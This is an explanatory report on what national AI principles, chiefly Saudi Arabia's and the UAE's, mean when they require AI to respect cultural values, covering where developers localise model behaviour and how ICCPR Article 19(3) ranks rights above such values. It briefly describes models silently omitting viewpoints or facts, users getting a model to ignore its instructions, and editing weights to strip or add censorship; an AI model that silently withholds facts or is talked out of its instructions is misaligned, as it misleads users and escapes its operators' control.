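# What national AI principles mean when they require alignment with cultural values

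## The documents that ask AI to respect cultural values, and the ways a model can be changed to comply

National AI principles are a government's statements of how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. Many require AI to respect a country's cultural, religious, social or national values, often in the same sentence as human rights. For example, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the state body in charge of AI policy, published seven AI Ethics Principles in September 2023. *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says that under the "Humanity" principle developers should base AI systems on "fundamental human rights and cultural values". In this report, a cultural-values clause is any passage of this kind in a principle, guideline, standard or law. Human rights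 are the rights in international treaties, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), unless a text defines them otherwise.

SDAIA attaches controls to each of its principles, and Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024) summarise these controls in *Artificial Intelligence Law*. Under the Saudi clause, a developer must define how its system will align with fundamental human rights and with Saudi cultural values, and must set up a way of assessing the system against both. The controls do not specify what changes this requires. A company that runs one chatbot for users in Riyadh, Lagos and Toronto could meet the first requirement by improving the chatbot's Arabic, refusing to write jokes about religion, or steering users away from criticism of the government. It could also change nothing, on the view that its existing rules on dignity and discrimination already cover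 the point.

Such vagueness is common. Younas (2025) writes in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that culture in AI ethics is "frequently invoked but rarely theorized". National strategies also agree on general words while differing a good deal on specific values. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national AI strategies and found ethical use of AI among the principles of 68, but human rights among the goals of only 23. Fewer than 35 included respect for human dignity. The sample left out strategies with no English text, which is a limitation when the subject is culture.

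### Kinds of document and their legal force

A principle names a value in a sentence or a short paragraph. SDAIA addresses its principles to practically everyone who builds, uses or is affected by AI in Saudi Arabia, from ministries to consumers, but they are not binding by themselves. A charter is a list of principles that a government adopts as a public commitment. The ninth item of the United Arab Emirates' charter, reproduced in KPMG's *The future of AI governance*, combines "protecting fundamental rights" with placing human values at the centre of innovation. A guideline adds advice for the people doing the work. MOCAI's *AI Ethics*, an official UAE document, pairs the principle "We will give AI systems human values" with guidelines for carrying it out. Lawyers call all of these soft law, meaning texts that carry no legal penalty of their own.

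Technical standards, issued by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set out procedures or measurements that an auditor can check. They are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. SDAIA says organisations may rely on an ISO standard for AI risk management, but no Saudi law adopts it, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. An auditor would need an agreed test to certify "cultural alignment" in the same way. SDAIA's 2026 risk management framework repeats the Humanity principle and takes Islamic values as its foundation, but it does not provide such a test. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* describes the framework as a governance tool with no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules.

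Statutes and the regulations ministries issue under them bind everyone within their scope, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. China's rules on generative AI are binding in this way, and they require providers to uphold the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve values. Saudi Arabia has no statute specific to AI, according to CMS.

Two documents with the same vocabulary can put very different pressure on a developer. Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, compared five documents that international bodies published between 2019 and 2023. They found transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness in all five, but the means of enforcement had little in common. UNESCO relied on education and on adapting norms to local culture, the OECD on flexible coordination between governments, the European Union's institutions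 on binding regulation, and the Council of Europe on human rights law.

Soft law can also gain force from outside, probably most quickly through procurement. A ministry that buys a chatbot can copy the principle into the contract, and a supplier who ignores it is then in breach. SDAIA has prepared for this in a small way, since its ethics checklist marks which items bind third parties, as Meenagh and colleagues report. Gowling WLG expects companies to use the newer risk framework in contracts and supplier checks, and expects the framework's accountability principles to influence later decisions on liability. SDAIA launched that framework as a "national reference" for public and private bodies, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026).

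Licensing and registration work more slowly but reach companies that never sell to the state. A regulator that decides who may run a service can require providers to respect a set of principles before they start. SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy moves in this direction. It would introduce registration for certain applications, ethics labels tied to a company's level of compliance, and audits of high-risk systems, according to *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) by the consultancy Access Partnership. The draft covers individuals as well as companies and public bodies. SDAIA closed its consultation on 3 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026).

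Older laws carry penalties that the Saudi principles lack. A developer who disregards the principles may also be breaking the Personal Data Protection Law, which, according to Meenagh and colleagues, carries fines of up to 5 million riyals, doubled for repeat offences. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 is more relevant to chatbots. It carries fines of up to 3 million riyals, and its offences include producing or transmitting online material that impinges on religious values or public morals. Its drafters had websites and messages in mind, but a prosecutor could apply it to text from a model without needing an AI law.

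### Five things a cultural-values clause can require

The mildest reading of "respect cultural values" is that a system should handle the local language, customs and institutions well. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a test version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the national curriculum and local teaching methods. Such work rarely conflicts with anyone's rights, and most developers would want to do it anyway.

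Local defaults on contested moral questions are harder. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. One answer might start from the user's needs and finances, another from the duties of a child. Neither is false, and a clause could require that the answer in a given country start from the view most people there hold. Without such a requirement, a model still favours some values. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that language models can recognise differences between cultures and still lean consistently towards particular values. One group of researchers found that models mostly favoured long-term orientation, a preference for future rewards over immediate ones, in every language and with every prompting method they tried.

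A clause may also require a model to omit content that offends religion or morals, such as a comic sketch about a prophet or an explicit love story. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship, where the model openly declines, from soft censorship, where it answers but silently leaves out a viewpoint or a notable fact. The difference matters to users because they know to look elsewhere after a refusal but may not notice a silent omission.

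Some clauses protect the state itself, along with its leaders and its account of history. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the political status of Taiwan produce refusals or the party line in the company's app. *R1dacted* (2025) distinguishes such behaviour from ordinary safety rules by comparing models. It calls a refusal global censorship if all the major models refuse the request, such as one for help with hacking, and local censorship if the model under study refuses but the comparison models answer. This method depends on the comparison group, so if every large developer adopted one country's rule, the same refusal would count as global.

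Finally, a state can name rights as its national values. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which is binding law, lists dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights as the values on which the Union is founded. A recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men violates European values in this sense, and the wording alone can hardly create a conflict between "our values" and "human rights". The UAE charter is harder to classify because it mentions fundamental rights alongside human values without explaining whether the two are the same.

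The Saudi phrase could have any of the five meanings. A developer who takes it to mean competence will spend money on Arabic speakers, while one who takes it to mean protection of the state will restrict what users can learn about their government.

### Where a developer sets a model's behaviour

A large language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next fragment of text. The product people use combines the model with several other parts, so a developer who wants it to behave differently in Saudi Arabia has to decide which part to change. Changing a model's language, tone, content or rules for one country is called localisation.

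The first way to change a model is through its training data. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, and it will contain little or no information about whatever is missing from that text. They can deliberately remove material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models, used a list of blocked terms to discard about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training run. Someone could draw up a similar list for blasphemy, but every user of the model would lose that material, including a historian of religion in another country. A search tool that fetches web pages during a conversation could also bring much of it back.

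In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This shapes how the model responds and what it refuses. Lin explains that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the original training text already had its own norms and gaps, so this stage is not the removable filter over a neutral core that many people picture. Anthropic used post-training to train its Claude models on a list of written principles called a constitution, and an early version included a cultural rule. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reproduces the rule, which favoured the response least likely to seem "harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". The rule applied to all users, including those in Western countries.

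A developer can train a separate variant for one country, but must then test and maintain two models. It can also train a single model to behave differently depending on the user's stated location. Developers usually state the location in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. They can rewrite these instructions in minutes without changing the model's weights, so the instructions can vary by country. Instructions are less dependable than training, since the model may misinterpret one or a persistent user may get the model to ignore one.

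A filter is a program, separate from the model, that inspects the question, the answer or both, and can block or replace them. DeepSeek's app has filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite responses on sensitive subjects, according to Lin. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat the sovereignty of Taiwan, the Chinese model Qwen3 Max returned an error code for some sensitive questions, which suggests that a filter had stopped them before they reached the model. Because the study used the models only through online services, it could not fully separate the effects of filters from those of training.

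The last layer is a set of rules that depend on location. The product infers a country from the user's account or network address, then selects a system prompt, a filter or a list of available features. These rules let a company offer one trained model in many countries and still vary its answers by location. But location is a crude stand-in for culture. A Saudi student in Paris, for example, would get the French settings.

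### Chatbots, developer access and downloadable weights

The form of release determines how many of these layers the developer still controls. The company behind a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT controls all of them and usually knows roughly where the user is, so it can comply with a national demand in one country only or launch a national edition. OpenAI has considered a national edition for the United Arab Emirates, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*.

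Many companies also sell access to their models to other developers, who build products on them. The customer writes most of the system prompt and knows the end users, while the original developer keeps control of the weights and any filters it runs on its servers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company divides this authority. Customers and users cannot override its hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and illegality, but their explicit instructions can change defaults, including tone and even point of view. A Saudi bank could therefore give its assistant a religious register that OpenAI would not choose for ChatGPT. A regulator who objected would have to decide whether to address the bank or OpenAI.

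The original developer has no control over how people use a model once they can download its weights. Anyone with suitable computers can run it without the app's filters and with their own system prompt.

| Layer | Can it differ by country? | Developer's own chatbot | Access for other developers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only with a separate model | Developer decides | Original developer decides | Already fixed; further training can add to it |
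| Post-training | With a separate variant, or one model trained to heed a stated country | Developer decides | Mostly the original developer | Whoever holds the weights can alter it |
| System prompt | Yes | Developer decides | Mostly the customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Filters | Yes | Developer decides | Both can add them | Whoever runs the model |
| Location rules | Yes | Developer decides | Both can add them | Whoever runs the model |

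Some of DeepSeek-R1's censorship is in its weights, so it remains when a user runs the model at home. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which the censorship also passed to smaller models trained to imitate R1. Lin recounts that outsiders have removed a good part of the censorship. Some trained R1 further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, while others located the weights most closely tied to censorship and edited them out. Both methods preserved most of the model's ability in other subjects. A ministry could use the same methods to add restrictions to a foreign model.

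## How human rights law ranks cultural values against rights

The Saudi principle joins "fundamental human rights" and "cultural values" with "and", which gives developers no guidance when the two conflict. Governments have argued at the United Nations for decades about which should come first. Those that joined the ICCPR accepted a test for part of this question, namely when they may restrict speech. The test is relevant to chatbots because most of what they produce is speech.

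### Four ways a text can relate values to rights

If a user asks a chatbot for a comic sketch about a prophet in a country where most people would find it offensive, the user's freedom of expression conflicts with a religious value. The outcome depends on how the text in force relates the two.

A text can list values and rights without ranking them, as the Saudi principle does. Such a text doesn't settle the case of the sketch, so the developer's policy staff or an official who later reviews the product will decide it. Two careful developers could reach different decisions without either breaching the text.

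A human rights text can let cultural values limit rights. People may then speak only as far as society's values allow. The chatbot therefore refuses the sketch, and nobody has to show that the refusal was necessary. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), an association of 57 mostly Muslim states, took this approach in Article 22 of its 1990 Cairo Declaration, which granted free expression only in ways not contrary to the principles of Sharia.

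A text can let rights limit values, as the ICCPR does. Culture may then shape a model's language, examples and defaults, but it may not take away anything that a right protects. The chatbot writes the sketch unless the state can justify forbidding it.

Finally, a text can define the values as rights, as Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union largely does. Religious tradition then has no separate weight against the sketch, although believers have rights of their own, such as protection from discrimination. A court still has to balance rights that conflict with each other.

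### The four steps of Article 19(3)

Article 19 of the ICCPR binds the states that have joined the treaty. The fullest guide to it is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts who monitor how states apply the treaty. The Committee's general comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but the lawyer Sandy Coliver, in *Article 19*, expected this one to carry strong weight in courts and to matter most in Asia and the Middle East, which had no regional bodies to rule on human rights cases.

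Article 19 protects opinions absolutely. It also protects expression, which includes seeking, receiving and voicing ideas of all kinds, through any medium, even when the ideas are deeply offensive. A person who asks a chatbot a question is seeking information, so a law on what the chatbot may answer falls under the article. Its duties fall on states. A refusal that a company adopts on its own initiative is not a state restriction, though companies have a separate responsibility to respect rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

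Unlike opinion, expression can be restricted, provided the restriction meets all the conditions in Article 19(3).

The first condition is that a restriction must be set out in law. People must be able to tell from the law what is forbidden, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion. The UN Human Rights Committee does not accept traditional, religious or customary law as a basis for restrictions. A regulator who tried to enforce a soft-law principle directly would fail this condition. Copying the principle into a statute would probably not be enough either, because a developer cannot tell from the words "respect cultural values" whether they forbid the sketch.

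Next, the restriction must serve an aim listed in the article: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. States may not add to the list. It does not include culture, national identity or social harmony, so a government that wants to protect them must show that its rule serves one of the listed aims.

The restriction must also be necessary. In *Ballantyne v. Canada* (1993), the Committee considered a Quebec law that banned outdoor commercial signs in English to protect French. It did not object to this aim, but it found against Canada because Quebec could protect French without banning English. A government must also show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, so a general worry about moral decline is not enough.

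The last condition is proportionality. The government must choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and the harm it prevents must be serious enough to justify the loss of speech. Whether a restriction is proportionate also depends on the form of the speech and the medium, and the Committee places particularly high value on open debate about public figures. Legislators must respect proportionality when they write a law, and officials and judges must respect it when they apply the law.

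Throughout the test, the burden of justification falls on the state that restricts speech, not on the speaker. The Committee warns states not to reverse the relation "between norm and exception".

### Public morals and the single-tradition rule

A cultural-values clause fits this test most easily as a protection of public morals, meaning a society's shared moral standards. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), on freedom of religion under Article 18, narrows this justification. The Committee observed that ideas of morality come from many social, philosophical and religious traditions, so a state that limits religious practice to protect morals must rely on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". In 2011 the Committee applied the same rule to expression and added that states must read any such limit in the light of universal rights and non-discrimination.

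Under this rule, a state may ban something that its main religion also condemns if people outside the religion could accept the reasons for the ban. A ban on depicting a prophet breaks the rule if only one faith's doctrine can justify it.

General comment No. 22 also provides that a state religion or majority religion may not reduce anyone's enjoyment of Covenant rights. The same applies to beliefs that a constitution or ruling party treats as official ideology, and the state may not discriminate against people who oppose that ideology. A ruling party's list of national values therefore gives a state no more justification for restricting speech than a religious text does.

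A government could reply that the rule leaves little content in public morals, because where nearly everyone shares one tradition, the shared standards will come mostly from that tradition. The Committee was once more accommodating. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), it found no violation when Finland's state broadcaster censored programmes about homosexuality, reasoning that public morals differ widely and that national authorities should have some discretion. Its position had changed considerably by *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a privacy case about Tasmania's criminal ban on sex between men, in which it refused to treat moral issues as exclusively a domestic matter.

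### Europe's margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty that binds Council of Europe members, has remained more deferential to national authorities. It calls the discretion it leaves them the margin of appreciation. The leading case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. An English court fined him for obscenity and ordered the seized copies destroyed, although the book was on sale in several other European countries.

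The European Court found no violation. It saw no uniform European conception of morals and thought that national authorities, in constant contact with their own societies, could judge better than international judges what protecting morals required. But it kept the final decision for itself, and stated in the same judgment that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

General comment No. 34 expressly rejects this approach for the ICCPR, because the Committee decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary. The European Court can therefore uphold a ban that the Committee would reject. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the Court upheld Austria's seizure of a satirical film that offended Catholics in the Tyrol. The Committee, by contrast, treats bans on disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, as incompatible with the Covenant, except for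 bans on advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, which Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit. An ordinary comic sketch about a prophet would not fall under that exception.

The European Court of Human Rights defers much less to governments on political speech. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), it ruled for a journalist whom an Austrian court had fined for attacking the chancellor in print. A government that invoked national values to shield itself from criticism would get little help from the margin of appreciation.

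### One restriction that could pass and one that fails

A statute requiring chatbots to refuse sexually explicit stories to users whom the provider knows to be under 16 could meet the conditions for limiting rights. It would meet the condition of law if it defined "explicit" and "knows" and parliament published it. It would serve morals and the rights of children, and its grounds would not depend on one tradition, since religious and secular societies alike keep such material from children. The government would need evidence that the stories do harm and that a milder measure, such as parental controls, would not be enough. The statute is more likely to be proportionate if adults keep full access and teenagers can still get factual answers about sex and health. A version that removed the stories for everyone, or that treated any mention of homosexuality as explicit, would probably fail.

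A statute might require chatbots to refuse any request for a leaflet criticising the king. This is plausible, since Thailand, a party to the ICCPR, punishes insults to the monarch with three to fifteen years in prison. The drafters could make the rule clear enough to count as law, but they would have to present its aim as protecting national security, public order or the king's reputation, because respect for the monarchy is not on the list of permitted aims.

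The statute fails the necessity test. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that all public figures, including heads of state, are legitimately subject to criticism, and that insult alone does not justify a penalty. It has expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. It also holds that penalising publishers or journalists solely for criticising the government, or the social system the government favours, "can never be considered" necessary, so a rule with that purpose would fail even with better drafting or lighter penalties.

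The Committee extends this reasoning to websites, search engines and other systems that spread information. That description fits chatbots, though the Committee wrote before they were in wide use. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, used Article 19 and the Committee's reading of it as its standard for judging models' answers about governments.

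The Committee also rejects general bans on mistaken opinions about past events. A law requiring a model to give only the official account of a massacre would therefore fail, even if that account were correct.

### The declarations that states cite for cultural particularity

Governments that favour more room for culture usually cite regional texts. Ministers from Asian states adopted the *Bangkok Declaration* (1993) at a meeting to prepare for that year's UN conference on human rights in Vienna. It is soft law, and milder than its reputation suggests. The ministers called human rights universal and stated that no violation of them could be justified, but they also stressed sovereignty and non-interference, and objected to "the imposition of incompatible values". Paragraph 8 says that while human rights "are universal in nature", states must consider them in a changing international context,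 bearing in mind national and regional particularities and differences of history, culture and religion.

The Vienna conference responded that June with the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), which is also soft law. Delegates kept the Bangkok phrase about particularities almost word for word but moved it into the clause that begins with "while". The main clause now makes it the duty of states to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems", so the particularities no longer qualify that duty. The delegates also called the universal nature of rights "beyond question" and said that states must eliminate violence against women that results from cultural prejudice.

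Campaigners from across Asia drafted *Our Common Humanity Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998), which the human rights centre HURIGHTS Osaka publishes. In it, they called governments' theories of Asian values "a thin disguise for their authoritarianism". The charter has no legal force, but it matters for any clause that appeals to a nation's values because it is evidence that people inside a culture disagree about what its values are and who may state them.

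The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) returned to the question in its 2012 Human Rights Declaration, which is also soft law. Article 7 begins with the Vienna wording on universal rights. It then adds that, "at the same time", states must consider how to realise rights in their regional and national context, with its different political, cultural and religious backgrounds. It omits the Vienna sentence that says states have a duty to protect rights regardless of their cultural systems. ASEAN's leaders partly repaired the omission in an accompanying statement, promising to carry out the declaration in accordance with the Vienna text. A government can therefore cite whichever of ASEAN's two documents better supports its position.

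The Arab Charter on Human Rights is a treaty that binds the states that have ratified it, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Article 1, in the translation published by the United Nations (2004), places the Charter's aims within "the national identity of the Arab States". The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Arab Charter on Human Rights* points out that Article 3 declares men and women equal within a framework of positive discrimination that Islamic Sharia establishes in favour of women. Article 32, which matters most for chatbots, guarantees freedom of expression and limits restrictions to aims much like those of the ICCPR, but it also requires people to exercise the freedom in conformity with the fundamental values of society. That requirement is separate from the listed aims and has no necessity test. A developer could cite it to justify refusing the sketch.

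The OIC's Cairo Declaration is soft law, and its 1990 version subjected every right in it to Sharia. Brookings' *The Organization of Islamic Cooperation's Declaration on Human Rights* argues that this version neglected the rights of women and non-Muslims, and that it used the language of Sharia to strengthen states and protect their sovereignty. The OIC revised the declaration in November 2020 to bring it closer to universal human rights, according to a summary by SUHAKAM, Malaysia's human rights commission. The preamble to the revised text, *The Cairo Declaration of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation on Human Rights* (2021), still ties people's freedom and dignity to "Islamic values and principles". The revision therefore moved closer to the UN texts but did not adopt their ranking of rights above cultural values.

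### What UNESCO put first

The Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity, adopted in 2001 by the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, puts human rights above culture. It is soft law. One article calls the defence of cultural diversity an ethical duty, but bars anyone from invoking cultural diversity to infringe human rights or limit their scope. The article singles out the rights of minorities and indigenous peoples. Cultural diversity in this sense includes differences within a country, so a government cannot easily use it to impose the majority's customs on everyone else.

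Twenty years later the member states adopted UNESCO's voluntary *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Recommendation warns in its preamble that AI may disrupt local and regional ethical standards and values. In a separate chapter on culture, it asks states to use AI to preserve heritage and endangered languages, to study how voice assistants affect dialects, and to make local works easier to find. The chapter mentions artistic freedom and plural access to cultural works, and has no provision for withholding material that offends a culture. Elsewhere, the Recommendation opposes narrowing the range of people's beliefs, opinions and expressions. Most of this matches the mildest meaning of a cultural-values clause, which is that AI should handle local language and customs well.

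Paragraph 65 ranks human rights above custom. States should ensure that those who build and use AI act consistently with human rights law, while taking "local customs and religious traditions" into full consideration, with due regard to the "precedence and universality of human rights". Paragraph 11 has the same effect. The document's values may conflict in practice, but any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This is close to the ICCPR test, although paragraph 11 doesn't list the aims that can justify a limit.

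Güzelergene and colleagues describe UNESCO's approach as "culturally adaptive". The label suits the methods, since a state may adapt how it carries out the Recommendation. But it could mislead readers about priorities, because paragraph 65 puts human rights ahead of custom.

The text is less clear about companies that work across borders. Under paragraph 120, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to them when they export to countries without any, while also respecting the importing country's domestic law. A developer cannot do both if its home standards protect criticism of leaders and the importing country's law forbids it. The paragraph also mentions international law, which favours the critic, but it does not rank the three.

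China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were members of UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation in 2021, but the United States was not. The Recommendation gave human rights precedence, whereas the phrase Saudi Arabia published in 2023 does not rank human rights against cultural values.

### Which states the ICCPR binds

The ICCPR had 175 parties on 26 March 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. Several of the states whose AI principles appeal most strongly to national or religious values are not parties. The Gulf Research Center's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR)* lists no signature or accession for Saudi Arabia, the UAE or Oman. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, although it applies in Hong Kong and Macao.

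| Region | Party to the ICCPR (year of joining) | Not a party |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Kuwait (1996), Bahrain (2006), Qatar (2018) | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Oman |
| East Asia | Japan (1979), South Korea (1990) | China (signed only) |
| Southeast Asia | Vietnam (1982), Philippines (1986), Cambodia (1992), Thailand (1996), Timor-Leste (2003), Indonesia (2006), Laos (2009) | Brunei, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore |
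| Europe and the United States | Every EU member state, Russia (1973, as the Soviet Union), United States (1992) | None of those named here |

States can limit what they accept when they join the Covenant. Bahrain and Qatar attached statements that preserve the position of Islamic law on matters such as women's equality and the family. The United States declared that people cannot rely on the Covenant's main articles directly in US courts. The Committee can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have also joined an optional protocol. South Korea, Russia and the Philippines have joined it, but Japan, Indonesia, Thailand and the United States have not.

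States outside the treaty are not bound by Article 19(3), however persuasive the Committee's reading of it may be. But all of them have joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which sets almost the same test for restricting what children may say and learn, though several entered reservations. Most have also endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in texts such as the Bangkok Declaration, but those texts are not legally binding.

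The gap affects how a developer reads "human rights" in the Saudi principle. If the term means the rights in the ICCPR, they can conflict with cultural values, and rights would prevail under a treaty that Saudi Arabia has not accepted. A lawyer in Riyadh could more naturally take it to mean the rights in the Arab Charter, which Saudi Arabia has ratified. The Charter requires freedom of expression to conform to society's fundamental values, so on this reading a chatbot that refuses the sketch respects both human rights and cultural values.

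## The Gulf states: religion, public morals and national identity

Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of Governance is an even closer source than the Arab Charter for what "human rights" means in the country. The Basic Law is binding and has served as the constitution since 1992. Article 26 commits the state to protecting human rights in accordance with Islamic Sharia, which allows religious values to limit rights.

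The AI principles of the Gulf states and their regional organisations are soft law and do not define their most important terms. Most of the rules a court could enforce come from cybercrime and media laws, which restrict what people may publish about religion, morals, rulers and national symbols.

### Saudi Arabia's Humanity principle

The Arabic text of SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), opens by citing the Kingdom's commitment to "human rights and its cultural values". In Arabic, "its" most naturally refers to the Kingdom, which leaves open whether the values of a Shia family in Qatif or a Filipino nurse in Jeddah are included. SDAIA defines 19 terms, including "data sample" and "reliability", but does not define human rights or cultural values.

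The Arabic text is labelled "first edition" and Meenagh and colleagues call the final text version 1.0, while Baker McKenzie and DataGuidance's *SDAIA publishes AI Ethics Principles version 2.0* call it version 2.0. All of them date it to September 2023, so the higher number probably doesn't mean that SDAIA later revised the clause.

SDAIA divides the life of an AI system into four phases: planning and design, data preparation, building and validation, and deployment and monitoring. Meenagh and colleagues summarise the controls for the Humanity principle, which apply in every phase. For example, a company that builds an Arabic homework chatbot for secondary-school pupils must define and assess the chatbot's alignment with rights and Saudi values, acquire its data properly, manage the data under an ethical framework and train the model towards outcomes that advance humanity.

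The controls set no standard for the definition, so in practice the company's own staff would decide what Saudi cultural values are. SDAIA expects each organisation to appoint an officer to run its responsible-AI work and an assessor to audit its systems, and the decision would fall to them.

Under the fairness principle, developers may not limit what a system does for people on grounds such as sex, race or religion. A company that gave Shia pupils worse help than the Sunni majority could not defend this as respect for Saudi culture.

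Rights also carry more weight than values in SDAIA's four levels of risk. A system counts as high-risk if it seriously threatens fundamental human rights, and its developer must assess it before and after a conformity check. SDAIA does not allow systems that pose an unacceptable risk to people's safety, livelihoods or rights, such as those that exploit children. No level depends on harm to cultural values, so insulting a prophet would not by itself move the homework chatbot into a higher level. This is only a difference in procedure, however, and the Humanity principle lists rights and values without ranking them.

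SDAIA's power to enforce the principles is uncertain. Meenagh and colleagues knew of no specific enforcement powers, although SDAIA can measure compliance and award badges for it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, however, describes SDAIA in its list of Saudi AI guidance as the principles' "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority".

Seven months after the principles, SDAIA used different terms in *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024), an AI ethics guide for executives. The guide follows the OECD's five principles and refers to "human values" such as freedom, equality and social justice. It also advises organisations to keep their systems in line with prevailing laws and to respect freedom of expression, privacy and data protection. It mentions prevailing law and free expression in the same sentence but gives no advice for cases where the law restricts expression, so it does not rank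 them either.

### Islamic values in the 2026 risk framework

SDAIA published its National AI Risk Management Framework in April 2026. Its general principles rest on Islamic values, including "justice, transparency, protecting rights, human dignity and doing no harm", according to Gowling WLG. A secular ethics committee could have written the same list, since "Islamic" describes the authority behind these values and adds no demand that people of other faiths would have to reject. The list would therefore fare reasonably well under the UN Human Rights Committee's rule against morals that derive from a single tradition. It is open-ended, though, so a regulator could add modesty or reverence for the prophets.

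The framework treats the protection of rights as an Islamic value. This resembles the European Union's practice of defining its values as rights, but if rights draw their authority from Islam, religious scholars can claim to define their limits. The framework does not give scholars this role, and its Humanity principle again lists human rights and cultural values together without ranking them.

Its method for scoring risks leaves much to developers. They sort risks into seven categories, including misinformation, privacy and security, and over-reliance on the system, but none is specifically for offence to religion or culture. A developer worried about a mocking sketch of a prophet could place it under "Bias, Discrimination and Harm", which includes hate speech. The developer then rates the risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two ratings to get a score between 1 and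 16.

Suppose a popular chatbot is almost certain to produce such a sketch at least once a year, which gives it the top likelihood score of 4. The total is 4, a medium risk, if the developer considers the impact low, but 12, a high risk that may call for a redesign, if the developer considers it high. The result therefore depends on how seriously Saudi society takes the offence, and the framework contains no guidance on judging that. It reserves the top impact level for the worst cases, such as threats to public safety, the loss of basic rights or large leaks of sensitive data.

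SDAIA's worked example does not test the clause. In it, staff at a government agency use a language model to draft internal reports and review everything it writes. The example lists eight risks, all rated medium.

### Social standards and community norms in the UAE

*The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the UAE Government in 2024, has twelve principles, most of them one or two sentences long. Their subjects include safety, privacy, algorithmic bias, "technological excellence" and public awareness of AI. The cultural-values clause is in the sixth principle, on human oversight, under which people should supervise AI in line with "ethical values and social standards" and correct errors or biases.

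The clause is therefore addressed to the people who check a system's work. A reviewer in Abu Dhabi might read an answer that treats dating as a normal part of teenage life. The answer could be accurate for many countries and still count as an error by local social standards. The reviewer could also use the clause to correct a job advertisement that insults women. The Charter does not specify whose standards apply or how a reviewer should tell a mistake from an unpopular opinion.

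Other principles favour the individual. The third supports diversity and respect for individual differences, the ninth and tenth refer to fundamental rights, and the twelfth calls for compliance with international treaties and local laws. The Charter, too, lists values and rights without ranking them. A developer facing a conflict would still have a practical reason to follow local law, because the UAE has not joined the ICCPR and local law carries penalties. The UAE Government's web page on the Charter, dated June 2026, adds the aim to "balance technological advancement with social values", a phrase that does not mention rights.

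MOCAI's ethics guide, from December 2022, gives more detail on how developers should identify a society's values. In it, MOCAI asks them to design systems that "adopt, learn and follow the norms and values of the community they serve". An organisation could identify the norms most relevant to the system's task in the community where it will be used, and document how the system handles them. The system could also learn new norms as society changes, provided it does so openly. Designers should consider checking the results with measures such as how often the system's moral decisions match people's.

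This procedure is the most concrete in any Gulf text, but it could produce a result the government does not want. Emirati citizens make up about a tenth of the country's residents. A developer who surveyed the people its chatbot serves in Dubai would mostly record the views of Indians, Pakistanis, Bangladeshis and Filipinos. If "community" means the citizens, or the values the state promotes, the guide would need a reason to exclude the other nine-tenths of residents.

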